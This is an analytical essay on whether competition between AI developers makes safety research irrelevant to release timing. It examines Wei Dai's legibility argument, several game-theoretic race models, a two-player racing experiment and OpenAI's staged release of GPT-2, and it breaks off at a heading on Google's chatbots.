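# Whether competitive pressure makes safety progress irrelevant to AI deployment timing

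## The argument that safety work hastens release, and the objection from competition

A frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability) decides when to release each new model. Before release, it has to finish both the model and its safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm the model can do. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers that catch misuse, monitoring, and limiting who gets access. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. These frameworks usually include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards.

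Release often happens in several steps. A developer may first use a model in its own work for some time, which is called internal deployment. It may then choose a staged release, giving the model to selected users before the public. The counterfactual delay for any of these steps is the time between the date it happened and the date it would have happened without concerns about safety.

If a developer is holding a model back until its safeguards work, safety research that gets them working sooner also brings the release forward. Some writers conclude that certain kinds of safety research do harm, because an earlier release leaves less time to solve other, less visible problems. Others answer that commercial and geopolitical races set release dates, so safety work affects how safe a system is but not when it is released.

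### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, cryptocurrency, AI safety and philosophy, introduced the current terms for this worry in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 4 November 2025. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand. An illegible problem is just as real, but these decision makers do not see it, do not understand it or do not take it seriously. Dai grants that legibility comes in degrees but treats it as all-or-nothing for simplicity.

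The argument then runs as follows.

1. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy a system, or to allow its deployment, while a problem they understand looks unsolved to them.
2. They may well deploy it while a problem they do not understand is unsolved, since they have no reason of their own to wait.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, and the system comes out earlier.
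4. The illegible problems are still there on that earlier date, and researchers have had less time to work on them.
5. If one of them could lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, the lost time may matter more than the problem that got solved.

Dai's argument is mainly about artificial general intelligence and the superintelligent systems that might follow it. He concludes that, for someone concerned about existential risk, work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value". He compares it to work on making AI more capable, which also brings deployment forward. By his logic, work on illegible problems does not hasten deployment, and making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for the solution.

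Dai states explicitly that a problem counts as open in step 1 if it appears unsolved on the information available to the people deciding. So a safeguard that does well in tests but fails in real use would hasten release exactly as much as one that works.

Readers asked for examples, and Dai gave some legible ones in the discussion under *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He thought the problems most likely to delay a launch were probably "wokeness" at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and, at most other companies, a model that says it wants humans extinct or that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. The list mixes a mass-casualty risk with problems that would mainly embarrass the company, and it implies that a problem's legibility depends on who is judging it.

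Examples of illegible problems are harder to give, because readers tend to dismiss problems that are illegible to them. Five days later, Dai listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, including the possibility that human morality is largely a by-product of status games, that power granted by AI will corrupt the people who receive it, that AI systems will manipulate people without anyone intending it, and that the economics of a world with general AI will concentrate resources in very few hands. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed Dai in June 2026, described illegible problems as crucial issues that almost nobody is paying attention to. The argument requires only that some of the problems on Dai's list are real and that time helps with them.

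Dai suspected that the same logic already lay behind older disputes, including the one over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He also gave a counterargument, crediting its substance to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: people may have to work on a legible problem before they can reach a less legible one. On this view, the knowledge gained justifies the effect on timing, whereas the objection from competition is that there is no such effect.

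### The halt assumption

Step 1 assumes that decision makers will hold back a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved. One commenter called this the halt assumption and was "a little skeptical" of it. The commenter argued that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, was plainly unsolved, yet nobody powerful was moving to stop. As an example, the commenter cited the Pentagon's announcement of a contract with xAI in July 2025, about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler".

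The episode happened as described. Fortune (2025) reported that an update to Grok had led it to produce racist comments one week before the Pentagon award, which was worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received awards of the same size under the same programme. But the episode is weak evidence about release dates, because the Pentagon was buying from four suppliers at once and Grok was already on the market. The award does suggest that a developer can have a public, widely understood failure without losing an important customer, which weakens one reason a developer might have for waiting.

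A second commenter went further, expecting competitive pressure to lead the people in charge to deploy a system even if they had been clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved safety problems. On this view, the problem is how much risk leaders are willing to take, and making safety problems clearer to them would not change that. The figure is a guess about leaders' behaviour, and the commenter gives no argument for it. But the objection has to claim that leaders would knowingly accept a risk this large if it is to hold for the most dangerous systems as well as today's.

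The commenters mostly take it as obvious how competition would have this effect. A developer that waits loses sales and attention to whoever ships first, and perhaps staff and investors later. It may also believe that waiting does little good, since a rival will release something just as dangerous in the meantime. This belief is more damaging than the commercial pressure because even a leader who cares a great deal about safety can hold it. One commenter made nearly this case about Anthropic, arguing that a reasonable developer could think the risk of inaction too high to justify stopping, even with legible problems unsolved. Governments can reason the same way about other governments.

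Competition may also act earlier, by affecting which problems leaders notice. Another commenter wrote that people with the right incentives can be "amazing at not noticing or understanding obvious understandable problems". If that is right, the money at stake affects which problems are legible, and a problem that researchers have explained well can become illegible again in the month before a launch. Another reader thought alignment was already legible and that elites ignored it for the usual reasons, including the economy and the arms race. This reader told Dai that he should want alignment to be cheap, because elites would then understand it overnight.

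Some of the doubts in the thread have little to do with competition. A commenter with a software background observed that companies have rushed releases ever since programs moved from physical discs to servers, because users can serve as testers and an update can fix a critical fault. A monopolist could have that habit too. Since both the habit and competition can lead a company to release early with known faults, such a release does not by itself show that competition was the cause.

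These comments expose a weakness in Dai's definition. The post defines a legible problem as one that leaders understand, "implying" that they are unlikely to deploy while it is open. The word "implying" builds the halt assumption into the definition, but leaders could understand a problem and deploy anyway. The dispute over timing depends on how often leaders who understand a problem wait for its solution.

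### Three versions of the objection

The claim that competition sets the date can mean at least three things, and they have very different consequences for Dai's argument.

In the fixed-date version, safety work never changes when a model is released. Leaving a problem unsolved would not delay release, however well leaders understood the problem. If this is true, Dai's worry is unfounded, because solving legible problems leaves no less time to solve illegible ones, and any safety it adds is a net gain. The comment about a 20% risk comes close to this version. This version is the easiest to refute, because a single model that a developer demonstrably held back for safety would disprove it.

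The short-delay version allows that developers wait, but only for weeks. A company might give its safety team a month and then ship regardless, so solving legible problems can bring the release forward by a month at most. Delays on successive models need not add up either, since a company can train the next model while testing the last. How much a lost month matters depends on what illegible problems need, and here Dai's own views weaken his conclusion. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists among its strategic points that AI risk is highly disjunctive, meaning that things can go wrong in many separate ways. Fixing a few of them helps little while the rest remain. Dai infers that short pauses may be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, in which case losing a short pause does little harm.

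In the selective version, safety work changes the release date for some kinds of problem but not others. The commenter who argued for it most directly used the case that had prompted Dai's post, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic. Part of Carlsmith's work there was on the model spec, a document setting out how a model should behave. A poor spec is a legible problem, but the commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic or anyone else would slow down over one. On this view, the spec would be worse without Carlsmith, but dangerously capable AI would arrive just as fast. The same company might still hold a model back because it gives usable instructions for making a pathogen.

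Of the three versions, the selective one fits most easily with Dai's own list of problems that hold up launches, which is short and specific. It is also the hardest to apply, because a general view about races is not enough. One has to know which problems actually stop a launch, at which company, and for how long.

### Dai's restatement, and the question of danger

Dai replied to the commenter with the software background by replacing "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". He wrote that the argument still holds, and that work on those problems has low or negative expected value for someone concerned with existential risk.

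The restated argument is valid, because solving a problem that keeps a model from shipping lets the model ship. But it is a different kind of claim from the original, which was that a broad and recognisable class of work, anything researchers' bosses understand, may do harm. The restated argument covers only the problems that turn out to hold back release, and it leaves open how many there are. If the fixed-date version is right, there are none, and the argument applies to nothing. Researchers also cannot tell by introspection whether a given project falls under it. The commenter Dai was replying to had come to care slightly less about protection against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse because of the original post, but doubted in the same comment that open legible problems reliably hold back a launch. Under the restated argument, that doubt bears directly on whether the change of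 mind was justified.

A different reply defends the halt assumption itself. When one commenter said that OpenAI and xAI seemed to release updates regardless of most alignment concerns, another answered that there were many bad signs, but that current releases "just aren't that dangerous". If a company ships a chatbot with known faults because it expects them to do little damage, we learn almost nothing about how it would treat a model it believed could kill people. On this reading, people who infer from the record up to late 2025 that leaders will never halt are extrapolating from cases in which the stakes were small and halting would have been odd.

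I find this reply stronger against the fixed-date version than against the others, and it has a cost for its own side.

If past launches with open problems are weak evidence about dangerous models, then so are past launches that went smoothly, and no record supports the halt assumption. The pressure to ship may also grow with the danger, since the most dangerous models are likely to be the most capable and valuable. Only evidence from models that their own developers believed to be seriously dangerous could settle the matter.

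### A simple rule for release dates

A small piece of arithmetic makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. It is an illustration only, and no developer is known to follow it. Let C be the day on which the model is otherwise ready, S the day on which its safeguards meet the developer's own bar, and D the tolerated delay, the longest wait for safety work that the developer will accept before releasing anyway. The model comes out on the later of C and S, but never after C + D:

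release day = min( max(C, S), C + D )

In this example, the model is ready on day 0 (C = 0) and the developer will wait 30 days (D = 30). The table shows the effect of safety research that makes the safeguards ready sooner.

| Safeguards ready, without the research | Safeguards ready, with it | Release, without | Release, with | Days brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | Day 40 | Day 30 | Day 30 | 0 |
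| Day 60 | Day 20 | Day 30 | Day 20 | 10 |
| Day 20 | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 10 | 10 |
| 10 days before the model | 20 days before the model | Day 0 | Day 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the developer runs out of patience on day 30 and ships with the safeguards unfinished. Finishing the safeguards 20 days sooner would not change the release date, but it would shorten the period in which the public has the model without adequate protection from 30 days to 10. This is the effect described in the objection from competition. When the safeguards would have been ready on day 20, within the tolerated delay, Dai is right, and each day saved on safety work brings the release forward by a day. When the safeguards are finished before the model is, the release date depends only on the model.

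The halt assumption sets D to infinity. In the top row's case, a developer who fits that assumption would release on day 40 instead of day 60, so the research would leave twenty fewer days to work on the illegible problems. The fixed-date version sets D to zero, and the short-delay version sets it to a few weeks. The selective version gives each problem its own tolerated delay, which might be long for pathogens and zero for a clumsy model spec.

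When several problems delay a release, the longest delay sets the date. Suppose that protection against misuse in biology will be ready on day 25 and protection against misuse in hacking on day 20, and that the developer is willing to wait 30 days for either. Halving the time needed for the hacking protection would still leave release on day 25. So even if a problem would delay release on its own, solving it sooner brings the date forward only if it would otherwise have been the last one solved.

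Research can also delay release. One commenter on Dai's post mentioned work on attacks against models, which could support a more cautious policy if attackers consistently succeed and defenders fail. Under the rule, a test that uncovers a new fault moves S later. If the safeguards were expected to be ready on day 10 and the fault delays them until day 25, release slips by fifteen days.

The rule's weakest part is that it treats D as fixed. A real developer's patience presumably shrinks when a rival is about to launch and grows with the harm it expects. The commenter who imagined a 20% risk of catastrophe was in effect claiming that D stays near zero however bad the danger gets, while the one who called current releases not that dangerous was claiming that D has been small because the danger has been small. They could agree on every fact about past launches and still disagree about how a developer's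 patience changes with the danger when a competitor is close behind.

One way for a developer to get round the rule is to weaken its safety standard. If the safeguards would meet the original standard on day 60 and a weaker one on day 5, adopting the weaker standard allows release on day 5, with no research done and no published deadline broken. From outside, this looks the same as a breakthrough in safety, because in both cases the developer announces that the model meets its requirements and then releases it. A release date is therefore little evidence of safety progress until one has checked whether the requirements changed.

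A developer can also release a model to fewer users at first, for example to selected customers on day 0 and to everyone else on day 40. Whether safety delayed the release then depends on which release is meant. The early release brings in some revenue and shows rivals that the model exists, so the developer may tolerate a longer delay before general release. As one reader of Dai's post pointed out, a catastrophe could also begin during testing or even training, before any release. For a danger of that kind, the time left to work on illegible problems ends when the developer first trains the system or uses it internally, and delaying the public launch does not extend it.

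## What models and an experiment say about racing and release dates

The arithmetic above assumed a figure for the tolerated delay, and game theory gives one way to derive it. A modeller writes down what each developer gains by being first and loses in a disaster, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. The modeller can then make safety cheaper or quicker to achieve and see whether the release date moves. Most of the modellers below were studying other questions, so several of the answers come from changing one number in their equations and solving again.

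### A leader that spends its lead on safety

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, which is the speed it could reach with no precautions, and chooses its safety level once. That level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its system causes no disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the rules, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

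Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1. They know each other's capability, and each thinks losing to the other is as bad as a disaster. The weaker team can score at most 1.1, by taking no precautions. If the stronger team wins ties, it can choose a safety level of 0.4, which lowers its score to 1.1, and still win. It chooses that level because more safety would lose it the race and less would only add risk. The chance of disaster is then 60%. If the weaker team's capability were 1.4, the stronger team could choose a safety level of at most 0.1 and still win, and the chance of disaster would be 90%.

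The risk depends on how hostile the teams are, as well as how far apart they are. If teams valued a rival's safe victory half as much as their own, the weaker team would have less reason to gamble, and the stronger team could raise its safety level to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams or increasing enmity can make a disaster more likely.

In the original game, a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety. Suppose research halves that loss of speed. The stronger team can still give up only 0.4 of speed before its rival catches it, so it gives up the same 0.4 and gets 0.8 of safety. Its system arrives on the same date, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. This is the fixed-date version of the objection, and here it follows from the players' incentives.

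In this game, the leader tolerates a delay only as long as its lead over the runner-up. Making safety easier to achieve changes the release date only when the leader can get all the safety it wants within that delay. If complete safety takes a quarter of the speed it originally did, the leader gives up 0.25, which is less than its lead. It has no reason to slow down further, so it keeps the remaining speed and finishes sooner. Dai's worry therefore applies to a developer far in front and hardly at all to one with a rival close behind.

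### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down, watch what their rival does and speed up again, which a team that chooses only once cannot do. Each firm sets its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

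Two patterns of behaviour matter most. In racing, both firms go at full speed forever. In pacing, they climb together along the threshold at speed g and run no risk. The results are easiest to see when the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ:

pacing can last if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

racing can last if λ ≤ (1 − g)α

The first condition compares two firms racing with two firms pacing. Racing adds 1 − g to each firm's speed, but the rival's progress cancels part of the gain, so profits grow only (1 − g)(α − β) faster. If the hazard is lower than that, each firm does better by racing even if its rival races too, and permanent pacing is impossible.

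The second condition concerns a firm whose rival will race regardless. By slowing down, the firm would give up (1 − g)α, a larger amount, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds this amount. When it does, a firm in the lead can gain by dropping back to the threshold for a while, because the hazard depends on the most advanced system. A hazard this high therefore rules out a permanent race.

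Between the two values, either pattern can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing until its rival catches up and then racing. The firm therefore races, for a gain of about 1.5%.

The table shows the effect on dates when α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is 0.4. The firms start level with each other and with the threshold. The last column gives the time they take to gain ten units of capability if no disaster stops them.

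| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lowest hazard at which pacing can last | Highest hazard at which racing can last | Pattern at a hazard of 0.4 | Time to gain ten units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Racing | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Racing or pacing | 10 or 14.3 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Pacing | 11.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Pacing | 10.5 |

Faster safety progress can therefore leave the release date unchanged, delay it or bring it forward. Firms that are racing go at full speed however fast safety progresses. If safety progress speeds up enough for them to start pacing, the system arrives later than it would have, because outrunning the threshold now gains them too little to justify the risk. Once they are pacing, further increases in the speed of safety progress bring the release forward. Neither Dai nor the objectors considered the possibility of a delay. Whether it happens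 depends on the starting point, because a leader already far above the threshold would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

Safety research can also make systems above the threshold less dangerous without raising the threshold, which has the opposite effect. With g at 0.5, a hazard of 0.8 is high enough for pacing to last, and the ten units take 20 units of time. Halving the hazard leaves only racing, which cuts the time to 10. The firms in the model know the true hazard, but real leaders act on the hazard they perceive, which falls when researchers solve the legible problems, even if the illegible ones remain just as bad. This leads to Dai's conclusion without the halt assumption, since the firms in the model only compare profits with risk.

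In the middle range of hazards, pacing relies on each firm knowing that its rival will race if it does. That threat weakens when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after a fixed lag. If the lag is six months and g is 0.5, a firm that secretly races has a lead worth three months of full-speed development by the time its rival notices, and it keeps that lead afterwards. Beyond a certain lag, a firm gains by cheating and pacing breaks down, so long periods of internal deployment make restraint harder to sustain. The length of the lag doesn't matter at low hazards, where pacing fails anyway, or at high hazards, where it survives. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

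Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse, that the danger grows as teams know more about each other. In their model, teams cannot respond to what they learn, so they use knowledge of a rival's strength mainly to decide how much safety to cut. Developers today can respond within weeks, so the later result is the better guide.

### Races in which the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees with the claim that high risk stops a race. Two players each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, whose value rises over time. The first to deploy pays a cost I and collects most of the value if the system is safe, which has probability π. The other gets a share S, close to zero. If the system is unsafe, both suffer equally. A player will want to go first as soon as the value reaches

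I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Both players suffer the disaster's harm no matter who deploys, so that harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Tan concludes that players will deploy even when they expect to end up worse off, and that a more severe disaster widens the range of cases where this happens.

The formula still includes the probability that the system is safe, and raising that probability lowers the value at which a player deploys. If the cost is 10 and the loser gets nothing, a player deploys at a value of 20 when the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and at 12.5 when the chance is 80%. If the value doubles every year, the player deploys the safer system eight months sooner. Safety research therefore speeds up the race even in the model that comes closest to implying that nothing can slow it, because a safer system is more likely to deliver the prize.

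The two papers differ on whether holding back reduces the danger. In Tan's comparison, waiting does not make anyone safer, because the rival can still deploy the same technology at the same odds. In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, a leader that pauses holds back the whole frontier, at least until the other firm catches up. The closer the runner-up is, the more a real developer's position resembles the one Tan describes.

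Tan also considers players who think they are more careful than their rivals. Such a player has an extra reason to go first, equal to the loss from a disaster times the difference in the chance of safety. If the loss is 50 and the player gives itself a 50% chance of safety and its rival 40%, it deploys at a value of 10 instead of 20. Safety techniques that the rival can also use would close that gap and remove the extra reason to hurry, while techniques kept in-house would widen the gap. The effect of safety research on timing therefore depends partly on whether researchers publish it.

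Release dates themselves are the subject of Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*. Two firms improve their models over time, and the first to release takes the larger share of the market. Each would like to wait, but neither can afford to let the other go first. They release at the moment when leading becomes as good as following:

first firm's share × discounted value now = second firm's share × discounted value at its best later date

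This condition leaves out harm to the public because the firms do not bear it. In Qi's example, the first firm takes 70% of the market and both firms release at time 0.38, in the model's own units. A monopolist would wait until 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64. If researchers halved the harm an AI model does at any given quality, the firms would still release at 0.38.

That changes when firms have to pay for the harm. With a tax equal to the harm, Qi's firms release at 0.78. If the harm halves, so does the tax, and the same equations give a release date of about 0.63. Liability has a similar effect in Tan's model. If a player must also forfeit 10 when it deploys an unsafe system, raising the chance of safety from 50% to 80% lowers the threshold from 30 to 15. That drop equals a full year's growth, compared with eight months' without the forfeit. In both models, making developers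 pay for damage delays release and makes the date more sensitive to safety research.

### Three laboratories and a calendar

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the problem in months. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research always gets 5% of computing power. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

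Slowing down gives safety research more time, which lowers the hazard. Gan calculates how large a reduction a lab would demand in exchange for one more month of delay:

under a common rule for all labs: r

for a lab in a race: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is now the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own part of the hazard it creates. The second term is the gain from taking the prize away from the others. With Gan's numbers, the common rule requires a reduction of 0.25% a month, while the race requires 8.3%, or 33 times as much. Three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, whereas under the common rule they finish in 69 months with a 6% chance.

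The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose that speed. The model is more informative about what happens when something changes, and Gan varied how productive safety research is. The table shows the reported risks alongside finishing times, most of which come from putting Gan's research shares into the paper's formula for arrival dates.

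| Productivity of safety research | Racing labs finish in | Chance of catastrophe | Labs under a common rule finish in | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the baseline | 14.6 months | 89% | 80 to 90 months | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times the baseline | 16.9 months | 66% | 58 months | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 15.6 months | 59% | 50 months | 4.3% |
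| Twice | 14.6 months | 44% | 40 months | 3.5% |

Making safety research 25% more productive than the baseline brings the finish forward by about a month in the race and by eleven months under the common rule, so competition shrinks the effect that worries Dai but doesn't remove it. The racing labs are still safer than at the baseline, with the chance of catastrophe falling to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if they had kept to their original speed. Across the three higher rows, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. But safety research in this model reduces every kind of hazard. If some of the danger came from illegible problems that the research did not address, losing the month would do more harm and the safety gain would be smaller.

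The top row of the table shows the opposite effect. Improving safety research from three quarters of the baseline to the baseline delays the racing labs by more than three months. When safety research achieves very little, waiting for it is hardly worthwhile, so the labs race as fast as they can. This resembles the switch from racing to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The number of competitors has a larger effect than any of these changes. Two labs take 27.7 months, while four take 14.6, because they put all computing power not reserved for safety into capability. Splitting the industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to Gan's summary of a related result by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in *The AGI race and existential risk* (2026).

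Gan also tested whether one developer's restraint is pointless, as is commonly believed. When one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction when all three do so.

### An experiment with pairs of players

None of these models shows that people behave as the equations require. The best direct evidence comes from an experiment based on an earlier model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, developers copy whichever strategy has paid best. Unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development, but a developer who chooses it runs a risk of losing everything. In a short race for a large prize, safe strategies prevail only if that risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% when s is 1.5. As a group,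 developers would do better with safe development whenever the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% for the same s.

Making safe development faster can cause a delay here too. At a risk of 75%, unsafe developers prevail and cover 100 steps in 67 rounds. If research speeds up safe development until the unsafe route is only 1.1 times as fast, safe developers prevail whenever the risk is above 70%. They therefore prevail at 75%, and they take 73 rounds to cover the same 100 steps.

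Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this into a two-player game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through the online research platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and about 44% were South African and 11% Polish. Each received £2 and could earn up to £5 more.

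Participants played in pairs as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a company forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit (worth two pence), and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player with more steps then won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Players could always see each other's choices, earnings, risk and position.

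A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. Losers faced no setback.

Under these rules, a little unsafe play can raise a player's expected earnings, but a lot lowers them. In a nine-round game where the risk of a setback is capped at 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe can expect about 99, because that one choice is enough to win by half a step and carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

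From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found almost no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). They had also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% condition later. It differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, which was barely significant.

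The remaining findings come from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that players responded to their opponents. A player who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 34% higher for each step they were behind. This estimate was barely significant in one of the two most detailed analyses (p = 0.048), and it was smaller and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, being ahead was instead associated with more unsafe play. In the simpler analyses, which average over what happened in the previous round, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. Some of this is circular, because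 players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

The experiment has large gaps as evidence about release dates. Every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Nobody chose when to release anything, and the researchers did not vary how much safety slowed players down. The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models above concern harm that everyone shares. The experiment does suggest that a developer's patience may depend more on a rival's latest move than on the size of the danger. If company leaders are at all like these participants, one hasty release could shorten the delay that every other company will tolerate, whatever the state of its own safeguards.

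### Which assumptions hold the date still

A large prize for the winner makes firms release early, but it doesn't make the release date insensitive to safety. In Qi's example, cutting the first firm's market share from 70% to 55% delays release from 0.38 to about 1.05, and with equal shares the firms wait as long as a monopolist. In all of these cases, halving the harm to the public doesn't change the release date, because the firms keep the profits and other people bear the harm.

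When developers share in the damage from an accident, safety progress usually affects the release date. The exceptions are races in which they have no room left to adjust their speed. Armstrong's leader would lose if it slowed down any further. Gan's four labs already spend all they can on capability. Fudenberg and Koh's firms go at full speed whenever they race, and they are more likely to race when progress is hidden. For a real developer, then, the claim that safety progress doesn't affect the release date is most plausible when a rival is close behind, each company's progress is secret and others would bear the harm from an accident. It is less plausible when the developer has a clear lead, is liable for harm or is bound by a rule that also binds every competitor.

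The models leave out several things that could give a developer room to delay a release. Developers already face lawsuits, but liability appears only as a policy that Qi and Tan propose. In Gan's model, the labs earn nothing from customers during the race, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, profits rise with capability whether or not buyers trust the product. A bank that refuses to use an unreliable model gives the developer a commercial reason to wait until the fault is fixed and then release at once. Regulators are also mostly absent, though Qi considers a minimum standard that every model must meet before release, and Dai's argument applies to any model that such a standard holds back.

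Developers can also change what they release instead of when. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a player that decides not to wait can still build a less capable version that it understands better. Safety research might then let a developer release a more powerful model on the same date. Qi also models staged release, and finds that the limited stage gets shorter as the advantage of being first grows. In that case, competition would reduce the number of weeks between release to the first customers and release to the general public, without changing the date of the first release.

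## From GPT-2 to the chatbots of 2023

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back a language model at some point between 2019 and 2022, at least partly for safety reasons, and later released that model or a successor. Comparing what the companies knew when they held the models back with what they knew at release gives a rough test of whether safety or competition determined the release date.

### GPT-2 in 2019

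OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI withheld it because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, and instead published a version less than a tenth of the size. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions while selected partners studied the biggest ones.

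| Date | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | Some other researchers could reproduce its results |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many groups could already train something about as capable as this version |
| August 2019 | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Others had released larger models, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

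Critics said that GPT-2 was too easy to copy for the delay to achieve much. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, called the work "very easily replicable" in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, but thought the staged release might set a useful precedent. In August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they had trained at Brown University, and described the work in *OpenGPT-2*. They pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate. Anyone could now get a model like GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule for about two more months because it wanted to test a staged release from start to finish.

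The problem that had worried OpenAI was still unsolved when the full model came out. OpenAI had written in August that a useful detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI's estimate of the harm had fallen. There was no known misuse, and survey respondents rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72.

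This wait of nearly nine months refutes the fixed-date version of the objection, in which safety concerns never move a release. It doesn't support the halt assumption either, since OpenAI understood the problem and released the model anyway. But the GPT-2 case provides little evidence about commercial pressure. OpenAI was not selling the model, so it lost no customers by waiting. Other groups affected the decision mainly by making the delay less useful. For the next few years, developers mostly added safeguards and then released their models, until Anthropic returned to the earlier approach by withholding Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

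### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

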